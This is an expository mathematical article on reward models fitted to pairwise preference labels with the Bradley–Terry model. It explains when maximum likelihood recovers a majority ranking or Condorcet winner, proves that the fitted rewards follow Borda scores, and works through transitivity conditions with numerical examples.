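# When a reward model fitted to pairwise labels recovers a ranking or a Condorcet winner

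## Reward models, pairwise labels and what it means to recover a winner

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for better responses. Developers of language models train reward models because most people cannot write down exactly what makes a response good but can usually say which of two responses they prefer. To produce a label, a labeller, who may be a person or another AI system, sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Developers fit the model to thousands of labels or more, after which it can score responses that no labeller saw.

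The technique is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic pipeline in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow users' requests. Next, they collect preference labels and train a reward model on them, usually a language model with a small added layer that turns its final internal state into a single score. Finally, they sample responses from the first model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the first model towards higher scores. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example from Amazon, an eight-stage recipe whose last stage, RLHF, handles open-ended quality, where no program can check the answer. That stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%.

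Some uses of the scores need only their order. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. The training recipe for *Helios* (2025), a language model for the energy sector, includes rejection sampling, in which the reward model ranks candidate answers and the best become new training data. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) works out an idealised case in which training multiplies each response's original probability by exp(βr) and rescales, where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training favours higher rewards. With β = 5, a gap of 0.8 between two rewards multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response against the other by about 55. Ranking the wrong response first does harm in all of these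 uses.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Fix one prompt and write r_i for the reward of response i. Let p(i,j) be the preference probability, the chance that a labeller drawn at random prefers response i to response j. Fitting rewards to labels requires some assumption about how the two are related, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Each response has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths. With strengths written as e^r, this becomes

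p(i,j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a gap of 0 into a probability of one half and a gap of 1.1 into about three quarters. Equivalently, the gap between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that one response beats the other.

Developers fit the rewards by maximum likelihood: they look for the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. If the labels are independent their probabilities multiply, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. A minus sign then turns the search for a maximum into the search for a minimum. The result is the negative log-likelihood, the loss that training reduces:

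L(r) = −Σ log σ(r_w − r_l).

The sum runs over the labels, with w the response that the labeller chose and l the one that the labeller rejected.

Suppose that the current rewards are 1.0 for response A and 0.2 for response B. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts that A wins with probability σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69. If the labeller chose A, the label adds −log 0.69 ≈ 0.37 to the loss. If the labeller chose B, it adds −log 0.31 ≈ 1.17. With equal rewards, either choice would add log 2 ≈ 0.693, a reference point that *OR Else* (2026) also gives. The difference grows as the gap widens. At a gap of 5, a label that agrees with the rewards adds 0.007 and a label that contradicts them adds 5.007. The loss therefore depends on how lopsided the labels on a pair are as well as on which side has more of them, and this causes most of the problems with majorities.

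Adding a constant c to every reward leaves the predicted probabilities and the loss unchanged, because (r_i + c) − (r_j + c) = r_i − r_j. A reward of 3 therefore has meaning only relative to other rewards. To fix the values, statisticians commonly require the rewards to sum to zero or set the reward of one chosen response to zero, and neither convention affects the order. Multiplying every reward by 2 also preserves the order, but it changes the predicted probabilities. For example, a gap of 0.8 becomes 1.6, and the predicted probability rises from 0.69 to 0.83.

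Labellers normally compare responses to the same prompt, so the labels leave the rewards free to shift by a different constant for each prompt. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code, gives no basis for comparing scores between the two. The analysis is simplest when the reward is unrestricted, meaning it can take any value on each response independently. A neural network ties the scores of different responses together through shared parameters, which creates further difficulties.

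### Majorities, winners and cycles

Response i beats response j by majority when p(i,j) is greater than one half. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response. A strict majority ranking is an ordering of all the responses, without ties, that places i above j exactly when a majority prefers i to j. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "pairwise majority consistent ranking". There can be at most one such ranking, and its top response is the Condorcet winner, but a Condorcet winner can exist without such a ranking.

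Neither has to exist. The standard example, which Xiao and colleagues also use, divides the labellers into three equal groups:

| Group | Ranking | A against B | B against C | C against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| One third | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| One third | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A, by 2/3 | B, by 2/3 | C, by 2/3 |

Even when each labeller has a consistent ranking, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is called a cycle. No set of rewards can match these preferences, because that would require r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A. Maximum likelihood still returns rewards for such data, but they can't recover a majority ranking because none exists.

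A Condorcet winner can exist without a strict majority ranking. If the example had a fourth response D, which 60% of each group put first and the other 40% put last, D would beat each of A, B and C by 60 to 40. D would then be the Condorcet winner, but A, B and C would still form a cycle. If no pair is tied, such a case needs at least four responses. With three, if one response beats the other two, the majority between those two completes the ranking.

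A guarantee that a method recovers the majority ranking does not ensure that it recovers the Condorcet winner. Suppose a method returns the strict majority ranking whenever there is one. In the example with D there is none, so the guarantee does not apply and the method may put D third. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) treats the two properties separately because the ranking condition holds vacuously under a cycle, so the Condorcet winner needs its own argument. A guarantee about the winner does not cover the ranking either, since a method can put the right response first and order the rest wrongly.

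### Three targets

A reward model can "recover the winner" in more than one sense. It can recover the winner in the collected labels. If five labellers compare A with B and three choose A, then A beats B in those labels, whatever anybody else thinks. It can also recover the winner in the population from which the labellers came. If 60% of that population prefers A and a single labeller judges the pair, the label favours B with probability 0.4. With three independent labellers, the majority still favours B about 35% of the time.

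The share of labels a response wins is easy to confuse with the share of people who prefer it, because papers use similar notation for both. Xiao and colleagues write P(y ≻ y′) for the proportion of comparisons between y and y′ that y wins. Halpern and colleagues use almost the same symbol for the probability that a randomly drawn member of the population prefers y to y′. Xiao and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood recovers the strict majority ranking and the Condorcet winner when every pair has exactly one label. Under their definition, this result is about the collected labels, any one of which may record a minority view. The population of labellers may also differ from the people who will use the system, and no fitting method can remove that difference.

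A third target is the preference probabilities, p(i,j). This target is more demanding because the probabilities determine the majorities, and therefore the winner and the ranking if they exist, but can't be recovered from the majorities alone. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that the extra information can be useful when choosing between a safe option and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic, because it matters how strongly people prefer one outcome to another.

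The Bradley–Terry model can reproduce only some sets of pairwise probabilities. Fang and colleagues point out that n responses have n(n−1)/2 such probabilities. The model has only n − 1 free rewards to fit them, so with nine responses, 8 free rewards must fit 36 probabilities. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.6, then under the model A must beat C with probability 0.69. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, states that when the comparisons link all the responses together, an exact reward exists if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of compared pairs. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two chatbots, Xing found departures from this condition larger than sampling noise.

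A reward model can predict the wrong probabilities and still recover the right order. If A beats C with probability 0.65 instead of 0.69, and every pair has the same large number of labels, the fitted rewards predict about 0.585 for A over B, 0.585 for B over C and 0.665 for A over C. All three predictions are wrong, but the rewards still rank A above B above C, as the majorities do.

### Identifiability and consistency

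Recovering any of these targets can fail in two ways. The labels may not determine the target, so no method can reliably find it. This is a failure of identifiability. Or the labels may determine the target, but the chosen method returns something else, which is a failure of consistency.

A target is identifiable if any two populations that would produce the same labels, in the same proportions, also agree on the target. Suppose that labellers compare A with C and B with C but never A with B. Two quite different populations fit the same data:

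| Share of labellers | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| 10% | A, C, B | A, C, B |
| 30% | C, A, B | C, B, A |

In both populations, A beats C with probability 0.7 and B beats C with probability 0.6, so the populations cannot be distinguished using labels on those two pairs, however many are collected. In the first population, everybody prefers A to B, and A is the Condorcet winner. In the second, 90% prefer B to A, and B is the Condorcet winner. Maximum likelihood puts A first in both cases because the Bradley–Terry model infers the missing comparison between A and B from their comparisons with C. That inference would be sound if the model were true. What can be concluded from the data therefore depends on what one assumes about the labellers.

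Comparing every pair is not enough to recover some quantities. Halpern and colleagues show that, outside a special case, preference probabilities do not determine which response gives people the highest average satisfaction, even with only two responses. Two populations can split the same way on a pair while differing in how much each side cares.

In voting theory, a method is Condorcet-consistent if it puts the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. In statistics, an estimate is consistent if it converges on the true value as the data grow. When the goal is to recover the Condorcet winner in the population, both senses require the fit to put that response first given enough labels. An example from Xing shows that a Bradley–Terry fit can fail to do this. A beats B and A beats C with probability 0.60 each, and B beats C with probability 0.88. All three majorities agree with the ranking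 A, B, C, so counting votes pair by pair recovers it. But the Bradley–Terry fit, given unlimited labels spread equally over the three pairs, puts B first. It orders responses by Borda score, which is each response's average probability of being preferred to the others, and B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

The literature often uses one word, usually "recover", for both properties. Xing uses it for what the Bradley–Terry fit converges to and also for what no method could learn from the same labels, although the paper analyses the two separately. "Identifiable" also has more than one meaning. Kaufmann and colleagues apply it to the maximum likelihood estimate and say it requires a strongly connected comparison graph. Fang and colleagues, who remark that many works never define identifiability, distinguish this condition from the one for identifiability. For the Bradley–Terry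 model, identifiability up to the constant needs only that the comparisons link all the responses. A finite maximum likelihood fit exists if and only if the graph is strongly connected, meaning that however one divides the responses into two groups, each group contains a response that has won at least one label against the other group. Two responses, A and B, with one label between them are linked but not strongly connected. If A won, the loss keeps falling as A's reward rises further above B's, so no finite pair of rewards minimises it.

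## What the fitted rewards rank by

If every pair of responses has the same number of labels, the reward is unrestricted, and a finite maximum likelihood fit exists, then the fitted rewards rank the responses by Borda score. A response that beats every other one by majority comes first only if it also has the highest Borda score, which it may not have. The proof does not assume that the Bradley–Terry model is true.

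### The score equations

Let each pair of the n responses have m labels, and let p(i,j) stand for the share of the labels on i and j that i won. As m grows, this share approaches the preference probability in the population, and the derivation works for either meaning. If one groups the labels by pair, the loss becomes

L(r) = −m Σ_{i<j} [p(i,j) log σ(r_i − r_j) + p(j,i) log σ(r_j − r_i)].

At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to every reward is zero. The derivative of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x). For the pair k and j, a small rise in r_k therefore changes the log-likelihood per label at the rate

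p(k,j)(1 − σ(r_k − r_j)) − p(j,k)σ(r_k − r_j) = p(k,j) − σ(r_k − r_j).

The first term comes from the labels that k won and the second from those it lost. They simplify because p(k,j) + p(j,k) = 1. Summing over k's opponents and setting the result to zero gives one equation for each response:

Σ_{j≠k} p(k,j) = Σ_{j≠k} σ(r_k − r_j).

Statisticians call these the score equations because they call the gradient of the log-likelihood the score. The left side is k's win total, which is n − 1 times its Borda score. The right side is the win total the model predicts for k. The loss is convex, so any rewards that satisfy all n equations minimise it, and they are unique up to an added constant.

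The equations match only each response's total wins, so the model can overstate k's chances against one opponent if it understates them against another by the same amount. Two sets of labels with the same win totals therefore produce the same rewards, even if the pairwise majorities differ.

### From win totals to an order

To get from the equations to a ranking, Xiao and colleagues subtract one equation from another. Write S_i for the win total of response i. For any two responses i and j,

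S_i − S_j = Σ_{k≠i,j} [σ(r_i − r_k) − σ(r_j − r_k)] + [σ(r_i − r_j) − σ(r_j − r_i)].

The logistic function σ is strictly increasing, so if r_i is greater than r_j, every bracket is positive and S_i is greater than S_j. If the two rewards are equal, every bracket is zero and S_i equals S_j. If r_i is smaller, every bracket is negative and S_i is smaller than S_j. The rewards therefore give the same ranking as the Borda scores, including ties.

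Xiao and colleagues write the brackets as fractions and factor out e^(r_i) − e^(r_j), which leaves a positive sum. The last denominator in their printed proof should be e^(r_i) + e^(r_j), not e^(r_i) + e^(r_k), but the error does not affect the sign. Their lemma allows any weights m_ij and m_ji that add up to the same m for every pair. When pairs have unequal numbers of labels, the brackets carry different weights and may differ in sign.

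The argument still holds with a ridge penalty. The penalty adds (λ/m)r_k to the right side of each score equation, so the difference gains (λ/m)(r_i − r_j), which has the same sign as the other terms. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the theorem in this form because the penalised loss always has exactly one finite minimum, even on data where the plain loss has none.

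### Five labellers and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the Borda order and the majority order differ. Five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats both red and green by three to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. All five people prefer red to green, so the strict majority ranking is blue, red, green.

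Counting wins gives a different order. Red has 7 wins (5 over green and 2 over blue), blue has 6 (3 over each of the others), and green has 2 (both over blue). Jean-Charles de Borda's 18th-century voting rule gives the same totals, because a colour gets one point each time a voter ranks another colour below it.

With blue's reward set to zero, maximum likelihood gives red about 0.31 and green about −1.24. More exactly, the values are 0.305 and −1.241, which lead to these predictions:

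| Pair | Observed share | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 1.000 | 0.824 |
| Green over blue | 0.400 | 0.224 |
| Blue over red | 0.600 | 0.424 |

Dividing the win counts by the five labels per pair gives the totals that the fit must reproduce:

| Colour | Predicted wins against the other two | Predicted total | Observed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.576 + 0.824 | 1.400 | 7/5 |
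| Blue | 0.424 + 0.776 | 1.200 | 6/5 |
| Green | 0.176 + 0.224 | 0.400 | 2/5 |

All three equations hold even though every pairwise prediction is wrong by 0.176. The model understates red's share against green, green's against blue and blue's against red. Each colour's share is therefore too low in one pair and too high in the other by the same amount, so its total is right. The error on blue and red is large enough that the model puts blue's share below one half when it is actually above. The fitted rewards therefore rank red above blue and miss both the majority ranking and the Condorcet winner.

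Suppose instead that three of the five people rank red, blue, green, one ranks blue, red, green, and one ranks green, blue, red. Red now beats blue by three to two and green by four to one, which makes red the Condorcet winner. The win counts are again 7, 6 and 2, so the fitted rewards are again 0.31, 0 and −1.24. We therefore cannot tell from the rewards alone which colour the majority preferred.

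In the original example, whether the fit puts red or blue first depends on where people rank green. If the five people compare only red and blue, the fit puts blue ahead by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Adding green, which all five rank below red, puts red ahead by 0.31, though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Red beats green five times and blue beats green three times, so red gains two more wins than blue, which exceeds blue's one-vote lead over red.

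This also gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude from known results on voting. If two of the three people who favour blue claimed to prefer green to red, red's wins would fall from 7 to 5 and green's would rise from 2 to 4. Blue would still have 6 wins and would receive the highest reward.

Some people would defend the choice of red because it is nobody's last choice, while two of the five put blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable responses over those with narrower but stronger support. They also report the usual criticism that the rule can reward bland responses over distinctive ones. Later training amplifies the choice. In their idealised model with β = 5, a reward gap of 0.31 multiplies the odds of red against blue by about 4.6.

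Maura-Rivero and colleagues also tested the problem on Gemma, an open language model from Google, using simulated voters and a prompt that asked for a favourite colour. Standard RLHF supported the majority's choice less reliably than a method that trains directly on pairwise preferences.

### When the responses come from a sampling distribution

Developers often draw the responses for comparison from a language model, which produces some responses more often than others. Suppose that they draw the two responses in each comparison independently from a distribution μ, in which response j has probability μ_j > 0. If the same response comes up twice, count the result as a tie, so that p(k,k) = 1/2. Halpern and colleagues show that the derivative of the expected loss with respect to r_k is then

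μ_k Σ_j μ_j [σ(r_k − r_j) − p(k,j)].

Setting this to zero and dividing by μ_k gives

B_k = Σ_j μ_j p(k,j) = Σ_j μ_j σ(r_k − r_j) = G(r_k), where G(t) = Σ_j μ_j σ(t − r_j).

Here B_k is a weighted Borda score, the chance that k wins against an opponent drawn from μ. The self-comparison does not affect the fit, because its observed value of 1/2 equals the prediction σ(0). Including it makes the sum run over the same opponents for every response, so a single function G relates all the rewards to their scores. Otherwise, the sum for red would leave out red and the sum for blue would leave out blue, giving two different functions. Since G is strictly increasing, the rewards rank the responses in the same order as the weighted Borda scores.

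When every response is equally likely, B_k equals (S_k + 1/2)/n, which is how Siththaranjan and colleagues define the Borda count. This count ranks the responses in the same order as the average over the other responses alone.

Unequal sampling can change the order, even with unlimited labels and fixed preferences. In the five-labeller example, the weighted scores of red and blue differ by

B_red − B_blue = 0.4μ_green − 0.1(μ_red + μ_blue) = 0.5μ_green − 0.1.

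The fit ranks red first if green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses, and blue first if green makes up less. With green at 10% and the other two at 45% each, the fitted rewards are 0 for blue, about −0.21 for red and about −1.49 for green, which matches the majority ranking. A developer could therefore swap red and blue by changing how often the model writes green, which ranks last either way.

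The result depends on independent draws, which make the frequency of each pair proportional to μ_iμ_j. Other unequal pair frequencies do not, in general, produce a Borda order of this kind.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

The fit also has an interpretation in terms of probabilities. Take one pair, and suppose that i wins a share p of the labels while the model predicts q. The average loss per label splits into two parts:

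−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The first part, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), measures how divided the labellers are, and no choice of rewards can change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the corresponding result for a whole dataset. Apart from a constant, the loss is proportional to the average divergence over pairs, weighted by how often labellers compare each pair. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the Bradley–Terry model closest to the observed preferences by this measure, even when no such model matches them exactly.

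Closeness in this sense depends little on whether the model gets majorities right. If the model predicts a tie on a pair that splits 60 to 40, the divergence is only 0.020. The same prediction on a unanimous pair gives 0.693, about 34 times as much. In the colour example, the fit has a total divergence of 0.333 over the three pairs. Requiring blue's reward to be at least as high as red's raises the lowest possible total to 0.348, reached when the two are equal and 1.39 above green. The fit ranks red above blue, against a narrow majority, because this lets it predict the other two pairs better.

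The divergence falls to zero on every compared pair if and only if some set of rewards reproduces all the observed probabilities. In that case, as Pukdee and colleagues show, unrestricted maximum likelihood recovers the probabilities exactly, given unlimited data. One response then has a higher reward than another precisely when a majority prefers it, so the fit recovers the strict majority ranking if there are no ties. The sampling distribution doesn't affect the fitted rewards as long as every response has a positive chance of appearing, because the same rewards make the divergence zero under any weights.

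Pukdee and colleagues identify one way to build data that always fit a Bradley–Terry model. For each prompt, a developer draws the winning response from one distribution, p₊, and the losing response independently from another, p₋. The reward is then log(p₊/p₋). For example, suppose a good generator (p₊) writes responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a bad one (p₋) writes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A beats B in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of all pairs, and B beats A in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, so A wins three quarters of the pairs that contain both. The formula gives A a reward of log 3 and B a reward of 0, so the model's probability that A beats B is also σ(log 3) = 3/4.

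Conversely, any Bradley–Terry preferences could have come from a process of this kind. But in such a dataset, the winner is whichever response the good generator wrote, and nobody judges the pairs. An exact fit therefore recovers the difference between the two generators, which may not reflect what people prefer.

### Who proved it

Recent papers on RLHF, including those of Xiao and colleagues and Maura-Rivero and colleagues, credit the Borda result to Siththaranjan and colleagues. Most of it is much older. Zermelo already had the score equations in 1929, when he used maximum likelihood to analyse the New York chess tournament of 1924, an application that *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026) describes. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, give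 the equations in terms of strengths π_k = e^(r_k):

π_k = W_k / Σ_{j≠k} [m_kj/(π_k + π_j)],

where W_k is the number of comparisons that k won and m_kj is the number between k and j. Multiplying both sides by the denominator gives W_k = Σ_{j≠k} m_kj π_k/(π_k + π_j), which again sets observed wins equal to predicted wins.

Zermelo's form also provides an algorithm, which puts the current strengths into the right-hand side, computes new ones, and repeats. In the colour example, if all the strengths start at 1, the first pass gives 1.4 for red, 1.2 for blue and 0.4 for green. These are proportional to the win counts, so they are already in Borda order, and later passes change only the gaps. Red's reward exceeds blue's by 0.15 after one pass, 0.23 after two, and 0.31 at convergence. Han and colleagues note that the algorithm converges from any positive starting strengths when a unique finite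 fit exists, though often slowly.

Bradley and Terry in 1952 and Lester Ford in 1957 independently rediscovered the equations. Halpern and colleagues also trace them through Henry Daniels in 1969 and Thomas Jech in 1983, and observe that all these authors assumed a Bradley–Terry model had generated the preferences. The derivation does not need that assumption, and later work on tournaments sometimes relaxed it. According to *Ranking Participants in Tournaments by means of Rating Functions*, Stob showed in 1985 that, under quite general assumptions, methods built on Zermelo's approach rank the players in a round-robin in the same order as their scores. When all teams play each other equally often, the order of their won-lost records is the Borda order, and in 2004 *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* described as "familiar" the fact that the model reproduces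 it.

Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009) made the link to voting explicit in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*. Halpern and colleagues credit them with the version closest to the theorem for sampled responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead cite a 2014 paper by Rajkumar and Agarwal that explored similar results.

Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the theorem to RLHF with what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity. They describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their labels makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and greatly harms the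 students who need the money. The fitted rewards depend only on how often each response wins, so they do not reflect the size of that harm.

Two later papers restate the theorem. Maura-Rivero and colleagues drop the ridge penalty and infer the ranking directly from the score equations because σ is increasing. This leaves a gap, since the totals for two responses are sums over different opponents, but either the subtraction or the self-comparison fills it. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that, when everyone in the population has a complete ranking, RLHF with no penalty for moving away from the original language model always selects the response with the highest Borda score.

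## When the fitted order agrees with the majority

A fit with equal weight on every pair ranks the responses by Borda score, so it reproduces the strict majority ranking if and only if the majority winner of each pair also has the higher Borda score. Some conditions on the preference probabilities guarantee this, and a stronger one guarantees the majority order even when some responses appear in the data more often than others. Throughout, the reward is unrestricted, a finite fit exists and no pair is exactly tied, unless an example states otherwise. Except where sampling error is discussed, there are enough labels for the observed shares to equal the preference probabilities. Proofs and numerical examples without a named source are original to this text.

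### Four conditions, from strongest to weakest

The strongest condition is that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly on every pair. A weaker condition allows another increasing curve in place of the logistic function σ. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) calls the resulting family linear stochastic transitivity. The family includes the Thurstone model, which uses the normal cumulative distribution function.

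Strong stochastic transitivity drops the common curve altogether. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, define it as follows: whenever i ranks above j and j above k,

p(i,k) ≥ max{p(i,j), p(j,k)}.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains the condition with a one-dimensional scale. The distance from i to k is at least as large as the distance from i to j or from j to k. If choice probabilities depend only on where the options lie on the scale, the choice between i and k should therefore be at least as lopsided as the other two choices.

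An equivalent condition, easier to use with Borda scores, is that if i beats j, then p(i,k) ≥ p(j,k) for every third response k. To derive it from the definition, suppose that i beats j. If j beats k, the definition gives p(i,k) ≥ p(j,k). If k beats i, then k, i, j is a descending chain, so p(k,j) ≥ p(k,i), which is the same inequality because p(k,j) = 1 − p(j,k) and p(k,i) = 1 − p(i,k). Otherwise, i beats k and k beats j, so p(i,k) is above one half and p(j,k) is below it. Conversely, suppose the condition holds and i, j, k is a descending chain. Comparing i and j against k gives p(i,k) ≥ p(j,k), and comparing j and k against i gives p(i,k) ≥ p(i,j).

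The low-noise condition comes from Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014), in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*. It requires that, for every pair,

p(i,j) > 1/2 implies Σ_k p(i,k) > Σ_k p(j,k).

Here a response may do worse than one it beats against some opponents, as long as it does better in total.

The weakest condition is that a strict majority ranking exists. Statisticians usually state it as weak stochastic transitivity. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) uses the definition that if i beats j with probability at least one half and j beats k with probability at least one half, then i beats k with probability at least one half. Without ties, this rules out every cycle of three. Any longer cycle would contain a cycle of three, so the majorities form a ranking.

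Each condition implies the next. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a higher reward does better against every opponent because σ is increasing. Strong transitivity gives the winner of a pair a total at least as high against third responses, and its win over the other response makes the inequality strict. Low noise means that the win totals themselves supply a ranking that agrees with every majority. Three responses are enough to show that none of these implications can be reversed:

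| A over B | B over C | A over C | Strongest of the four conditions that holds | Win totals of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 | Bradley–Terry model | 1.29, 1.00, 0.71 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Strong stochastic transitivity | 1.25, 1.00, 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Low noise | 1.30, 1.00, 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.60 | Strict majority ranking | 1.20, 1.28, 0.52 |

All four rows have the majority ranking A, B, C. The last row is Xing's example, in which the fit puts B first. In the third row, A beats B but does worse than B against C, so strong transitivity fails. A still has a higher total than B because its win over B is large enough.

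The example in the second row would fit a different increasing curve. With four responses, strong transitivity can hold even when no increasing curve fits. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.70, B beats C with 0.60, C beats D with 0.60, A beats C with 0.75, B beats D with 0.80, and A beats D with 0.85. These probabilities satisfy strong transitivity. But on a common scale, A would have to be further from B than C is from D, because 0.70 is greater than 0.60. Adding the distance from B to C to both would put A further from C than B is from D. A would then have to beat C at least as often as B beats D, but 0.75 is less than 0.80.

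The literature also uses moderate stochastic transitivity, which replaces the maximum in the strong condition with the minimum. Despite its name, it is not intermediate in strength between strong transitivity and low noise. Xing's example satisfies it, since 0.60 is at least the smaller of 0.60 and 0.88, but the fitted order is still wrong. The fitted order is correct in the low-noise row, even though that row violates moderate transitivity because 0.60 is less than 0.70.

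Preferences like Xing's could easily arise among real responses. Suppose that B and C are the same essay, except that C contains an obvious factual slip, and that A is an essay in a different style. Nearly everybody prefers B to C. The choice between A and either of the others is mostly a matter of taste, so 60% prefer A in both comparisons. Including C, a slightly damaged copy of B, therefore gives B a large win. A one-dimensional scale cannot represent these preferences because it cannot record that B and C are easy to compare.

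### Low noise and the 2014 theorem

Rajkumar and Agarwal asked which ranking algorithms converge to an optimal ranking, one that disagrees as little as possible with the pairwise preferences. When a strict majority ranking exists, it is the optimal one. They assume that the comparisons are drawn independently from an underlying probability distribution. When the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, they proved convergence for rank centrality, which is related to Google's PageRank, and for HodgeRank, a least-squares method. Under a low-noise condition, they proved it for a version of the Borda count and, "more surprisingly", for fitting the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood.

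The Borda result makes the theorem on maximum likelihood less surprising. With equal weight on every pair, low noise is both necessary and sufficient for the right order, however many labels there are. If some pairs come up more often, this still holds for a fit to the share of wins on each pair, with every pair counted once. A fit to the raw labels gives common pairs extra weight, so low noise no longer guarantees the right order.

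Rajkumar and Agarwal also give explicit bounds on how many comparisons suffice to recover the ranking exactly. For equal numbers of labels, a simple bound of this kind follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities is likely to fall from its expected value. Let each pair have m independent labels, and let γ be the smallest difference between the true win totals of any two responses. The observed difference between two totals is a sum over the labels. The m labels on the pair itself can each change it by 2/m, and the 2(n − 2)m labels against third responses can each change it by 1/m. The squares of these ranges add up to 2n/m, so the chance that the observed totals put a given pair in the wrong order or tie them is at most

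exp(−2γ²/(2n/m)) = exp(−mγ²/n).

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Under low noise, the fit therefore recovers the whole majority ranking with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (n/γ²) log(n(n − 1)/(2δ)).

In the low-noise row of the table, γ is 0.3. The bound then gives 137 labels per pair, or 411 in total, for a 95% chance of the right order. A small ridge penalty gives a finite fit for samples that otherwise have none. The bound depends on the gaps between win totals, which can be wide even when a majority is narrow. If A beats B only 51% of the time but does much better than B against everything else, few labels are enough to rank A above B.

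Rajkumar and Agarwal go further with a new algorithm based on support vector machines, a method for separating two classes of data. It requires only "generalized low-noise", which replaces the plain sum over opponents with a weighted sum for some choice of weights. When suitable weights are all positive, sampling responses in proportion to them would make an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit give the right order too. In Xing's example, A's weighted Borda score minus B's is 0.1(μ_A + μ_B) − 0.28μ_C, so the fit puts A first whenever C makes up less than about 26% of the sampled responses, compared with a third under equal sampling.

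### Strong transitivity and uneven sampling

A developer who samples responses from a language model usually does not choose μ, the distribution of those responses, and μ changes if the developer trains the model and collects a new round of labels. If the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from μ and every response has a positive chance of appearing, the fitted order does not depend on μ exactly when strong stochastic transitivity holds.

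For the proof, suppose that i beats j. Since the rewards follow the weighted Borda scores, it is enough to show that

B_i − B_j = Σ_k μ_k [p(i,k) − p(j,k)]

is positive. Under strong transitivity, the terms for third responses are zero or greater. The term for k = i is μ_i(1/2 − p(j,i)), which equals μ_i(p(i,j) − 1/2), and the term for k = j is μ_j(p(i,j) − 1/2). Together they give

B_i − B_j ≥ (μ_i + μ_j)(p(i,j) − 1/2) > 0.

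This holds for every pair, so the fit returns the strict majority ranking whatever the proportions in μ. The proportions still matter with finite data. If i and j are both rare and the third responses do not separate them, the gap between their scores can be very small, and detecting it may take many labels.

Conversely, suppose that i beats j but does worse against some k, and write d = p(j,k) − p(i,k) > 0. Let k make up a share 1 − ε of the sampled responses, and divide the remaining ε among all the others. The term for k contributes −(1 − ε)d to the difference, and the other terms contribute at most ε in total. Therefore

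B_i − B_j ≤ ε − (1 − ε)d,

which is negative when ε is less than d/(1 + d). The fit then ranks j above i, against the majority. A single violation of strong transitivity is thus enough for some sampling distribution to reverse a pair.

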